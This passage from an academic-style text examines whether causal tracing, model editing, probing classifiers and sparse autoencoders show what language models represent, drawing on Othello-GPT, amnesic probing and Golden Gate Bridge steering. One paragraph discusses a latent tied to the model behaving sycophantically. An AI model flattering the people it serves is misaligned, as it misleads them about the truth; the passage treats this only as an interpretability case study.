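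According to conceptual role semantics, the new state's content depends on what follows from it. The directions from Berlin and the nearby Roman sights are part of the role of a belief that the tower is in Rome. Someone with that belief would also infer that Paris has lost its best-known landmark, but the edited models in Thibodeau's examples still placed the tower in Paris. A holist would say that the state has a new content, which "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" only roughly describes. A molecularist has to decide whether the missing inferences are among those that determine content. If they are, the state doesn't have the content that the tower is in Rome, however often the model produces "Rome".

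Success semantics divides the model's behaviour in a similar way. A tourist who follows the model's directions to Rome will find the tower only if it is in Rome, while one who follows its advice on what to see in Paris will find the tower only if it is in Paris. An interpretivist could say that the model has two contradictory beliefs and that the wording of the prompt determines which one it acts on. A person might likewise keep giving visitors her old office address for weeks after a move while driving to the new office every morning. But she would notice the contradiction if someone pointed it out, and interpreters count that as evidence that she has beliefs about a single office. None of these studies tested whether an edited model would do the same.

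*CounterMoral* edits a model's moral judgments, and use has to explain even more of the content of the resulting states. If an engineer changes a model's verdict on lying from "wrong" to "acceptable", there is no obvious thing in the world, like the Colosseum, whose presence the new state could have tracked in training. An information-based theory would have to appeal to how people write about lying, but then the state might represent their opinions instead of the wrongness of the act.

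The engineer could also use the edited model to test for misrepresentation, which ordinary tracing does not do. She would run it on the Eiffel Tower prompt and replace the edited MLP's output with the original model's. If the model then answered "Paris", she would have corrected a known error by changing one activation. This would be a direct test only if she could also read the location from the activation, to confirm that the encoded location had changed from Rome to Paris and the tower's other properties had not changed.

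## Probing classifiers

In probing, a researcher tries to predict some property of the input from a network's activations. Unlike causal tracing, probing doesn't involve intervening on the network. The method has much the same strengths and weaknesses as information-based theories of content.

### Training a probe

The researcher runs the network on many inputs whose correct labels she knows, and records the activation vector $h$ at one layer for each. The network's weights stay fixed from then on. A linear probe has a vector of weights $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$ for each label $k$. It computes a total for every label and turns the totals into probabilities:

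$$t_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{t_k}}{\sum_j e^{t_j}} .$$

With three labels and totals of 2, 0 and 0, the probe gives the first label a probability of 79%. If that label is correct, the loss on that input is about 0.35 bits. Gradient descent adjusts the probe's weights to lower the average loss, and the researcher then tests the probe on inputs she left out of training. A non-linear probe is usually a small network with one hidden layer. If the property is a quantity, such as a year, she can report $R^2$, the share of the quantity's variance that the probe accounts for.

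A probe's score means little without a baseline. If half the squares on a board are empty, a probe that always outputs "empty" is right half the time. Researchers therefore also train probes on a network with random weights, or measure how well a simple rule predicts the labels without using any activations.

### Chests, keys and beakers

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, tested whether two language models, BART and T5, keep track of changes that a text implies but doesn't state. For example, if a chest contains only a key and a player picks up the key, the chest is now empty. They fine-tuned the models on transcripts of a text game called TextWorld and trained a linear probe to label propositions such as *contains(chest, key)* as true, false or unknown.

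A single probe handled every proposition and took two vectors as input. The same language model produced the first vector, $e$, from an English description of the proposition. The second, $h$, was the average of the activations at the words for the chest and the key. The probe then computed $e^{T} W_k h$ for each answer $k$, where $W_k$ is a matrix of learned weights.

The probe on T5 was entirely correct for 96.9% of objects and pairs of objects, but always guessing an object's most common state scored 81.8%. Its accuracy on whole situations is more informative, because it got 53.8% of them completely right, while the same guessing rule got 1.8% and a probe on a randomly initialized model got 11.3%. T5 reached 38.9% even without fine-tuning on the game, so its training on ordinary text accounted for much of this ability.

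They also tested which words' activations carried the information. In TextWorld, they could decode an object's state almost as well from mentions of a different object as from mentions of the object itself (93.2% against 94.6% for T5). In a second dataset, Alchemy, which describes people pouring coloured liquids between beakers, the words that introduced a beaker carried information about its later contents, while the words for other beakers carried hardly any. If carrying the information were enough to make an activation a vehicle for that content, the activations at "key" in TextWorld would often represent whether the chest is open.

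For Alchemy, they added an intervention. One text described emptying the first beaker, and another described emptying the second. They took the activations for the second beaker's description from the run on the second text and put them into the run on the first. Neither text described both beakers as empty, but 75.4% of the instructions that T5 then wrote were consistent with both being empty, compared with 37.9% before the swap. Because the swap replaced everything these activations carried about the beaker, it tests use only indirectly, as causal tracing does.

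### Othello-GPT

A board game gives researchers more control than a story does. In Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. This can happen to the same disc many times in a game. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT, the model in Coelho Mollo and Millière's example, with one token for each square where a player can place a disc. After the model was trained on random legal games, its top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorization can't explain this, because another copy trained on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

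Kenneth Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square on the board as black, white or empty. The best linear probe got 20.4% of squares wrong, not much better than the 26.7% on a network with random weights. The best non-linear probe got 1.7% wrong, against about 25% on the random network. They concluded that the model represents the board non-linearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same trained model but relabelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy.

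The labels matter so much because a disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let $c$ be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black exactly when $m$ and $c$ match, which no linear probe can detect. A linear probe can still tell empty squares from occupied ones. About 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that identified those and guessed the colour of each disc would be right about 53% + 47%/2, or 76%, of the time. The linear black-and-white probe of Nanda and colleagues scored 75%.

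Anyone who knows whose turn it is can work out whether a piece is "black" from whether it is "mine", and vice versa, so a measure of information alone gives little reason to prefer either as the content of the model's internal state. "Mine" is the better candidate because probes can read it more easily and because describing the board that way makes the rules for a legal move the same for both players.

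Both groups tested whether the model uses the board. Kenneth Li and colleagues changed the activation by gradient descent, keeping the probe fixed, until the probe reported a board with one square altered:

$$h' = h - \alpha \frac{\partial L(g(h), B')}{\partial h} ,$$

where $g$ is the probe, $B'$ is the altered board, $L$ is the loss and $\alpha$ sets the step size. They repeated the change at later layers, because those layers otherwise partly restored the original board. If $B'$ allowed $N$ legal moves, they compared these with the model's $N$ most probable moves and counted every move wrongly included or left out. The model made 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. For boards that no legal game could reach, it made 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. The model can't have met those positions in training, so it must have put its answer together from the states of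 the squares.

With the new labels, a much simpler intervention worked just as well. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations, which cut the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc cut them from 2.73 to 0.02.

In the second half of a game, however, the researchers could often read the legal moves from an earlier layer than the one where they could read the complete board. Changing the model's internal representation of the board still changed its moves at that stage, with 0.11 errors against 1.99, so the model was still using the representation. They suspect that the model also has a simpler method for nearly full boards, where most of the remaining squares are legal moves. If so, removing the board information late in a game might do little damage, even though the model normally uses it.

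Later work extended these results to other systems. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, on Othello and found that all of them learned the layout of the board and that their board features were similar. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) probed two networks that simulate the video games Breakout and Pong. Linear probes could read the state of the game nearly as well as non-linear ones, and interventions indicated that the networks use this information.

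### Why a successful probe proves little

Without such interventions, it is hard to say what a good score shows. Let $Z$ be the property, $s$ the input and $h$ the activations of a whole layer. The activations are a fixed function of the input, so someone who already knows the input learns nothing more from them. It follows that

$$I(Z;s) = I(Z;s,h) = I(Z;h) + I(Z;s \mid h) \;\ge\; I(Z;h) .$$

This is the data-processing inequality. It also applies between layers, so no layer carries more information about a property than the input or any earlier layer. If whatever carries the most information about an Othello board were what represents it, the representation would be the input list of moves, before any processing by the network. The amount of information doesn't settle which link in a causal chain does the representing, just as it didn't settle which link a state represents in the distance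 problem.

In 2020, Tiago Pimentel and colleagues used this inequality to argue against the common advice to keep probes simple. Since a probe's loss gives only a lower bound on the information in a layer, a researcher who wants to measure that information should use the most accurate probe she can find, however complex. But if different sentences always produce different activations, the layer has exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences do, and she learns nothing about the network by measuring it. On their view, someone who insists on a simple probe is asking how easy the information is to extract, rather than how much of it there is.

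A linear probe can easily extract a property from a network that hasn't learned it. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that linear probes can be accurate for a large class of properties even when a network's weights are random, provided the network is wide enough. In a simulation where two numbers determined each input, a linear probe recovered both almost perfectly from about 100 random features.

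They also suggest running the probe in reverse, to see how much of the variance in the activations the property accounts for. This share was over 99% in a network trained to make the two numbers dominant and about 20% in a random one. Six pretrained vision models fell between those extremes on this and related tests. The reverse test helps distinguish a trained network from a random one, but a network could rely heavily on a property that accounts for very little of its activity. Probes on a random Othello-GPT did badly, so random weights don't make every property easy to read. A board after 30 moves is a much more complicated function of the input than a pair of coordinates, so the probes' success on the trained model is stronger evidence.

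### Control tasks and conditional probing

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a test in 2019 for whether a probe is learning the task on its own. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "cat" might always be 17 and "run" always 3. A probe can succeed at this control task only by memorizing each word's label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

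"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" compared probes on ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard. Each probe was trained to predict parts of speech and, separately, labels assigned to words at random. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, which gives it a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were about equally accurate on parts of speech, but the second could learn almost any labelling of words, so its success is much weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. A linear probe on the second layer was slightly less accurate, at 96.6%, but more selective, at 31.4 points, probably because the first layer makes it easier to identify the word and so to memorize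 its label.

Conditional probing, which Hewitt and other colleagues introduced in 2021, takes a different approach to the data-processing inequality. It measures *usable* information, which depends on a chosen family of probes $\mathcal{V}$. Let $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid h)$ be the lowest expected loss that any probe in the family can achieve with the activations $h$. The usable information that $h$ adds to some baseline $B$, such as the identity of the word, is

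$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Z \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid B, h) .$$

Suppose that the best linear probe for parts of speech has a loss of 0.40 bits when given the word alone, 0.38 when given the activations alone, and 0.10 when given both. The activations therefore add 0.30 bits of usable information to the word, such as whether "run" is a noun or a verb in the sentence. Comparing only the first two losses would hide most of this gain, because the activations have lost information about which word it is. By comparing the loss for both with the loss for the word alone, Hewitt and his colleagues found usable information about parts of speech in deeper layers than earlier studies had.

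The data-processing inequality doesn't hold for usable information, because computation can make a property easier to read. In Othello-GPT, the accuracy of linear probes for the "mine" and "yours" labels rises from 90.9% at the first layer to 99.6% near the end. An information-based theory that counts only usable information can therefore explain why a late layer represents the board better than the list of moves does. But this explanation depends on the choice of $\mathcal{V}$, which again raises Harding's open problem of which probes to admit.

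### Information without use

Yanai Elazar and colleagues showed in 2021 that a network can carry easily readable information without depending on it. Their method, amnesic probing, removes a property from the activations and measures how the network's predictions change. They applied it to BERT using iterative null space projection, the erasure method that Harding criticizes. When they removed information about parts of speech from the last layer, BERT's accuracy at predicting words it could see in the input fell from about 94% to 62%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to about 90%. When they removed information about where phrases begin and end, accuracy stayed at 94%, although a linear probe could find these boundaries fairly well. Across the properties they tried, a probe's accuracy did not predict how much the property mattered to the network's predictions.

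To check for collateral damage from the erasure, "Amnesic Probing" removed random directions for comparison. It also gave the correct labels back to the model to see whether its performance recovered. The result for phrase boundaries is still uncertain, because BERT might have used the information in a non-linear form that survives the erasure.

A probe may also point in the wrong direction even when the network does use the property. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, probed Llama-2-7B for the years in which famous people were born. For a probe that minimizes squared error, the weight on each principal direction of the activations (one of a set of uncorrelated directions) is

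$$w = \frac{\text{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n} ,$$

where $\text{cov}$ is the direction's covariance with the birth year, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is a penalty on large weights. Suppose one direction has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 2, and another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.5 and 10. The second direction explains a hundredth as much of the variation in birth years as the first, but gets 20 times the weight. With $\lambda/n = 1$, the weights become 0.4 and 0.001.

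The same thing happened in Llama. The probe without a penalty accounted for about 93% of the variance in birth years, measured on the people it was trained on. The researchers then replaced one person's activation along the probe's direction with another's, to see whether the model would place the first person in the second's decade. The squared error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A probe with a large penalty accounted for only 75% of the variance but reduced the error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 of a direction trained specifically to change the output.

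If an intervention along a probe's direction has no effect, the problem may be the probe. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty that makes interventions work best. This is sensible for finding the direction a network uses, but the probe's score is then no longer independent of the test of whether the network uses that direction.

Networks with equally readable information can also differ greatly in how they use it. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compared several networks that predict the results of a robot's actions so that the robot can plan how to push a block into place. In four of them, linear probes for the block's state, the robot's actions and similar properties gave $R^2$ values within about 0.03 of one another, but the robot's success rate with these four networks ranged from 49% to 93%.

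### Kepler and Newton

Kepler could predict a planet's position by fitting an ellipse to its orbit, without knowing anything about forces. Newton explained the ellipses by a force that depends on mass and distance. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a transformer is more like Kepler or Newton. They trained one with 109 million parameters on simulated orbits from 10 million solar systems, and it predicted positions in new systems with an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

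They trained the model a little further on a new task and looked at how it generalized, instead of using ordinary probes. Many properties may be readable from the same activations, and a probe can't show which of them the model uses. After learning from 1% of the true forces on the planets in our solar system, the model predicted the remaining forces poorly. They then trained it on forces from a larger set of solar systems and searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Searches on five samples of systems produced five different formulas, including one in which the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. The search recovered Newton's law, $F \propto m_1 m_2 / r^2$, for a comparison method that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

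This is good evidence that the model doesn't generalize in a Newtonian way. It is only a partial example of information without use, because the experiment doesn't establish that anyone could have read the forces from the original model's activations.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, reply that the failure came from details of the design. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens that had no relation to each other at the start of training. When Liu and colleagues probed its token vectors, they recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of only 0.86, too imprecise for calculating distances. They trained new models on continuous coordinates, adding noise to keep errors from building up. In a model with a context of 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the ellipse ($R^2$ about 0.998) better than the force (about 0.9). In a model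 with a context of only two positions, they recovered the force (0.999) better than the ellipse (about 0.9). Liu and colleagues call the first model Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

By the data-processing inequality, both models' inputs must contain information about the force. In the paper's data, the sun's pull depends only on the planet's position, which both models receive, and two successive positions are in effect enough to fix the orbit. The labels "Keplerian" and "Newtonian" therefore rest on the gap between linear-probe scores of 0.9 and 0.999. That gap is suggestive, but the paper reports no interventions. If someone changed the first model's activations so that a probe decoded a longer ellipse, and the predicted positions then followed that ellipse, we would have much better reason to call the model Keplerian.

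### Wrong boards and illegal moves

Probing tests the information criterion directly, as long as the researcher keeps the probes simple and tests them on new inputs. By itself, it doesn't test whether the model uses the information. The Othello interventions come close to testing use directly, because they change one square in the model's internal representation of the board, and the model then predicts moves that are legal on the new board. If the interventions had also disturbed other squares, the model would probably have made more errors.

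The interventions tested only the prediction of legal moves. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned models trained on Othello, including a transformer, on new tasks that depended on the board, and found that they generalized poorly. Both results are consistent with Harding's account, which treats representation as relative to a task, but Yetman would take the poor generalization as evidence against the claim that the models represent the board.

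To study misrepresentation, researchers have to look at the model's mistakes. Li, Nye and Andreas note that their experiments leave open whether errors in a model's text come from errors in its representation of the situation. A researcher can test the same question in Othello when the model plays an illegal move, by decoding the board from its activations and checking whether the move would have been legal on the decoded board.

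A wrong square in the decoded board isn't enough to show that the model has misrepresented anything. The best linear probes get 0.4% of squares wrong, or about one square in every four boards, while the model's top move is illegal once in 10,000. So most of the wrong squares must be either harmless, as many may be, or the probe's mistakes. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned models to output the whole board, and the wrong boards often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true ones. They suggest that the models group boards that allow the same moves. If so, the content of the activations may be closer to "a board on which these moves are legal" than to the exact position, and some of the wrong squares would not be errors about anything the model represents.

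The researcher therefore needs a comparison. The version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games is more useful here because about 5% of its top moves are illegal. Suppose 60% of those moves would be legal on the decoded board, compared with 5% of other illegal moves in the same positions. This would be strong evidence that the model made illegal moves because it represented the board incorrectly, though the evidence would still be indirect by the standards of the score sheet. To test this directly, she would use the interventions above to shift the activations towards the true board and see whether the model then played a legal move.

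### Where the labels come from

Probing depends on knowing the right answers. A short program can work out an Othello board from the moves, and the TextWorld software records what is in every chest. No similar source of answers exists for most of what language models read and write about.

As in causal tracing, the researcher has to think of the property first. The first Othello study labelled discs black or white because those are their colours, and so missed the linear encoding. Nanda and colleagues thought to label discs by whether the latest move had flipped them, and found that the model also encodes this and that changing the encoding affects its moves.

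Even with perfect labels, more than one description can fit what a probe has found. Nanda and colleagues imagine a neuron in a model of physics whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. We could call it a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, and both descriptions fit every value the neuron takes. How the model uses the neuron may favour one of them. Newton's law of gravitation divides by the squared distance, so a later layer that did this directly would not need the distance itself.

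A probe learns to predict the labels people supply, including the wrong ones. If the people who labelled the engineer's photographs had mistaken most foxes at dusk for cats, the best-scoring probe would classify foxes at dusk as cats too. This might suggest that the network confuses the two animals, even though the network distinguished them and the probe had learned to ignore the difference. The risk is greater for probes meant to detect whether a statement is true, because their labels are often only the labellers' beliefs.

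## Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only properties that someone has thought of and labelled in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks a model's activation vectors into simpler parts without labels. Researchers don't have to decide beforehand what to look for, but they still have to examine the parts and find some way to tell what each one represents.

### Three directions in two dimensions

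The method relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that an activation vector is a sum of directions for different features. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) points out that if a model encodes far more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles, so they interfere with one another. This interference is tolerable if only a few features are active at once.

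The autoencoder has two layers. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list $z$, and the decoder uses $z$ to produce a copy of the original, $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that latent's direction in the model's activation space. In the simplest version, $\sigma$ sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimizes

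$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the latents' total activity, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. (Some versions keep only the $k$ largest activations instead, or silence every latent below a learned threshold.)

Suppose a model's vectors have only two entries, and the model uses three directions, each 120 degrees from the other two: (1, 0) for cats, (−0.5, 0.87) for bridges and (−0.5, −0.87) for tax law. An autoencoder with three latents uses these directions in both its encoder and its decoder, with no constants. For a text about cats, $x$ is (1, 0), and the encoder's totals are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. $\sigma$ sets the negative totals to zero, so only the first latent is active, and the decoder returns exactly (1, 0). With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is 0.1, all of it from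 the penalty.

A text about a cat on a bridge produces the sum of two directions, (0.5, 0.87). The first two latents each have an activation of 0.5, and the third has an activation of 0. The autoencoder uses the right directions, but its copy is (0.25, 0.43), half as long as the original. The squared error is 0.25 and the loss is 0.35.

The loss depends only on $x$, $z$ and $\hat{x}$. It would be the same if texts about cherries had produced the vectors we attributed to cats, or if no later layer of the model used them. An autoencoder therefore gives us candidate vehicles, but something else has to determine their contents. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* compares ordinary autoencoders with ones that were also trained to make latents match known concepts, such as "*actor* as the subject". Both kinds reconstructed activations well, but the ordinary autoencoders'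 latents matched the concepts less closely, as we would expect, because their training didn't specify the concepts.

Sparse autoencoders can also identify only one kind of vehicle, directions in activation space. Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that directions carry some of a transformer's contents and that distances between activations carry others, because attention computes with those distances. A list of latents would not include these distances.

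### The Golden Gate Bridge

By 2023, autoencoders trained on small transformers had produced latents for concepts such as DNA sequences and legal terms (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). In the best-known study, from 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a leading language model. Chalmers reports that their largest autoencoder had 34 million latents, of which about 100 were active at a time. Just under half seemed interpretable, although Claude itself did the interpreting. There were latents for Rwanda, neuroscience and sadness, and for just over half of London's boroughs.

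One latent fired most strongly for passages about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it. When the researchers amplified this latent, Claude began to talk obsessively about the bridge. The latent's label was therefore supported by both the inputs that activated it most (information) and the effects of intervening along its direction (use), the two sources of support that *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) lists for labels in general.

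Steering with a latent means changing its activation from $z_i$ to some chosen value $\tau$, which changes the model's vector to

$$x' = x + (\tau - z_i)\,d_i ,$$

where $d_i$ is the latent's direction. In the two-dimensional example, raising the cat latent from 0 to 1 on a text about a bridge moves the vector from (−0.5, 0.87) to (0.5, 0.87), the vector for a cat on a bridge.

Chalmers notes that other bridges could also activate the Golden Gate latent, which is the disjunction problem again. The steering result helps resolve it, because a latent for bridges in general shouldn't have made Claude talk about one specific bridge.

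A latent labelled "sycophancy" was active when the model was being sycophantic, but it may mark a disposition of the model instead of representing anything as sycophantic. Chalmers observes that someone can flatter people without thinking about flattery, or even having the concept. A state that accompanies and produces flattery could therefore meet both the information and use criteria without representing flattery, because it carries information about flattery and affects behaviour in a related way. Adrenaline similarly accompanies and promotes running away, but it isn't about running away. One way to test for the concept is to check whether the latent also fires when the model reads about a courtier flattering a king, and whether it then affects what the model concludes about the courtier.

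### Labels from inputs

Nobody can examine millions of latents by hand, so researchers usually have another language model label them. In a typical procedure, Korznikov and colleagues collected up to 15 of the texts that activated each latent most strongly and asked GPT-4o-mini for a short description of the latent. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini then used only this description to guess which of 100 other texts would activate the latent. Half of them did, so random guessing would be 50% accurate.

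A label can score high on this test even if it is far too broad. Suppose a latent fires on one text in 1,000, and that guesses based on its label are right for 90% of the texts that activate it and 90% of those that don't. Among 100,000 ordinary texts, 100 activate the latent, and 90 of these fit the label. But 9,990 of the others also fit the label, so fewer than 1% of the texts that fit it activate the latent. A latent for Siamese cats could get a good score with the label "animals" because few of the randomly chosen texts mention animals.

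The label also depends on which texts the researchers search. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, studied latents in Google's Gemma 2 that were listed as "dead" in the public database Neuronpedia because no text in its collection activated them. They wrote new prompts based on the words each latent seemed to promote. These prompts activated 62% of the dead latents in the residual stream, but only 9% of those in the MLPs. In most successful cases, a single word after the start-of-text marker was enough.

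### When the two labels disagree

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared labels based on inputs with labels based on outputs. One output method multiplies a latent's direction by the vectors the model uses to score each word in its vocabulary, which shows which words the latent would directly promote. The other amplifies the latent and records which words become more likely.

In a test of how well a label described a latent's effects, the model continued phrases such as "I think" while the latent was amplified, and then did the same for two other latents. A judge model had to pick the set of texts that fitted the label. For latents in Gemma 2's residual stream, it chose correctly 49.2% of the time with input-based labels, and 56.5% and 54.9% with the two kinds of output-based label, compared with 33.3% by chance. Input-based labels were usually better at predicting which texts would activate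 a latent. Combining input-based and output-based labels gave the best results on both tests.

They then read both labels for 100 latents whose labels had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41 latents. For 23, the output-based label was a more general version of the input-based one, and for another 23, the labels described different aspects that made sense together. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation. One latent with complementary labels fires for text about business competition and promotes words about war. Together, the labels suggest trade wars and bidding wars, which neither would have suggested alone.

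*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) found a sharper division. It gave each latent an input score and an output score. The input score compares the words the latent directly promotes with the words that activate it. The output score compares the promoted words with those that become more likely when someone amplifies the latent. Among 100 latents from every layer of two Gemma 2 models, few scored highly on both. High input scores were typical of the first half of the layers, and high output scores of the last third.

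For example, a latent in layer 22 had an output score of 0.81 for "hair" and an input score of 0. When this latent was moderately amplified, the model wrote about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. The latent resembles the cat unit in the case where the unit's only effect was to make the word "cat" more likely. A latent in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school".

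Arad and colleagues count the second result as a failure to steer because the text was no longer meaningful, though they note that it read like a continuation of the word "primary". The use criterion requires a state to affect processing in a way that suits its content, but the state doesn't have to make the model name that content. If the latent represents that the current word is "primary", its effect on the output is appropriate, and a low output score is not evidence that the model doesn't use the latent.

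Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, propose treating a latent as a pair of directions: an encoder direction that determines what activates the latent, and a decoder direction that determines what the latent adds to the residual stream. About a quarter of the latents they examined in Gemma 2 directly promoted a coherent group of words, such as "cold", "chilled" and "freezer", though this figure depends on their choice of thresholds. They tested 100 such latents in each of several layers of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Removing one usually changed the score of the word it was most closely tied to far more than removing a comparable latent that promoted no coherent group. Many of the other latents may have functions that a list of words would not show, such as directing attention to a position in the text.

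### The same latent in different contexts

Using a steering label also means assuming that a latent has roughly the same effect wherever it occurs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same latent in many contexts and compared how the scores of possible next words changed. They used the autoencoder's copy of the activations both with and without the latent, so that errors in the copy wouldn't look like effects of the latent. Few latents pushed the output in a consistent direction.

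They distinguish value-like latents, which concern stable information such as the country a city is in, from pointer-like latents, which help with an operation on whatever the prompt contains. For instance, if a prompt repeats a random string of words that includes "berry enlarged", the model should follow the second "berry" with "enlarged". The effects of removing value-like latents often fell into a few directions, while the effects of removing pointer-like latents mostly had no simple pattern.

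Pointer-like latents can still have content. The word "ditto", for example, has a constant meaning, although what someone agrees to by saying it depends on what the last speaker said. Conceptual role theories also predict that a state's effects will vary with the states around it. But the result counts against any label based on steering with only one or two prompts.

To find value-like latents, Hoang and colleagues tested whether they could transfer one property from one city to another. After they transfer Tokyo's country to Paris, the model should place Paris in Japan but still answer that people in Paris speak French. They searched for the smallest set of latents that could do this. The search selected 12,900 of the roughly 65,000 latents in one autoencoder, and 2,828 and 3,654 latents in two others. Some of these may have been unnecessary, but numbers this large don't fit the idea that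 each latent carries one concept and each concept has one latent.

### Random networks and random directions

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia language models and on copies whose weights they had randomized. In the larger models, automated labels predicted activations almost as well for the random copies as for the trained ones. This control is more demanding than the random labels in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks because the network itself has learned nothing.

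The labels for the random networks' latents could still have been accurate. A random network produces similar activations each time the word "cat" occurs, and words are already sparse because any given word is absent from most texts. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, even in late layers. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, a difference that the labelling scores did not reflect. Heap and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones.

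A latent for "cat" in a random network carries information about the word. A teleosemanticist would still say that the latent represents nothing, and would say the same of Coelho Mollo and Millière's untrained model.

Korznikov and colleagues restricted the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. In one version, each latent's direction had to stay close to its random starting point. On Gemma 2, these restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for the accuracy of automated labels, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. On the test of transferring one property between cities, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. On sparse probing, which tests how well one or a few latents can classify texts by topic or sentiment, they scored 0.69, compared with 0.72.

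The requirement that directions stay "close" to their starting points was fairly loose, however. The cosine of the angle between a direction and its starting point had to be at least 0.8, which let training freely choose a component of length up to 0.6 at right angles to the start. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the score for transferring properties fell to about 0.6, though some sparse probing scores still matched those of ordinary autoencoders. With tens of thousands of latents, a few will correlate with almost any topic by chance.

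They also made artificial vectors from 3,200 known directions, some of which occurred much more often than others. All four kinds of autoencoder they tried accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were common ones. If real models are similar, autoencoders may miss the rare features that safety researchers care about most. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate autoencoders, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

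In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether latents make better probes than whole activation vectors and found no consistent advantage. This is disappointing for anyone who wants a classifier, but it is weaker evidence about representation, because an ordinary probe can combine every entry of a vector to fit the labels, while a latent's direction is learned without them.

### AxBench

Steering has had similarly mixed results. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether a method can make a model write about a given concept while still writing fluently and following instructions. At layer 20 of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, steering with latents scored 0.191. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 1.075, and ReFT-r1, a method that needs training data for each concept, scored 0.630.

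Arad and colleagues reply that the benchmark chose its latents badly because it selected them by what activated them. When they used only latents with an output score of at least 0.1, the benchmark score at layer 20 rose to 0.546. But repeating the benchmark's procedure without this filter had already raised it to 0.293, an increase they attribute to different test instructions or an unstable judge model. At layer 31, the repetition raised the benchmark score from 0.140 to 0.387, and the filter added only 0.083 more. The filter also removed concepts whose latents had low output scores, so the filtered results cover fewer concepts.

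*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several steering methods and tasks, choosing the latents that correlated best with a behaviour was not the best way to produce that behaviour. The correlated latents may still have been labelled correctly, since they may represent something that the model detects but that has little effect on what it writes next.

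### Absorption and instability

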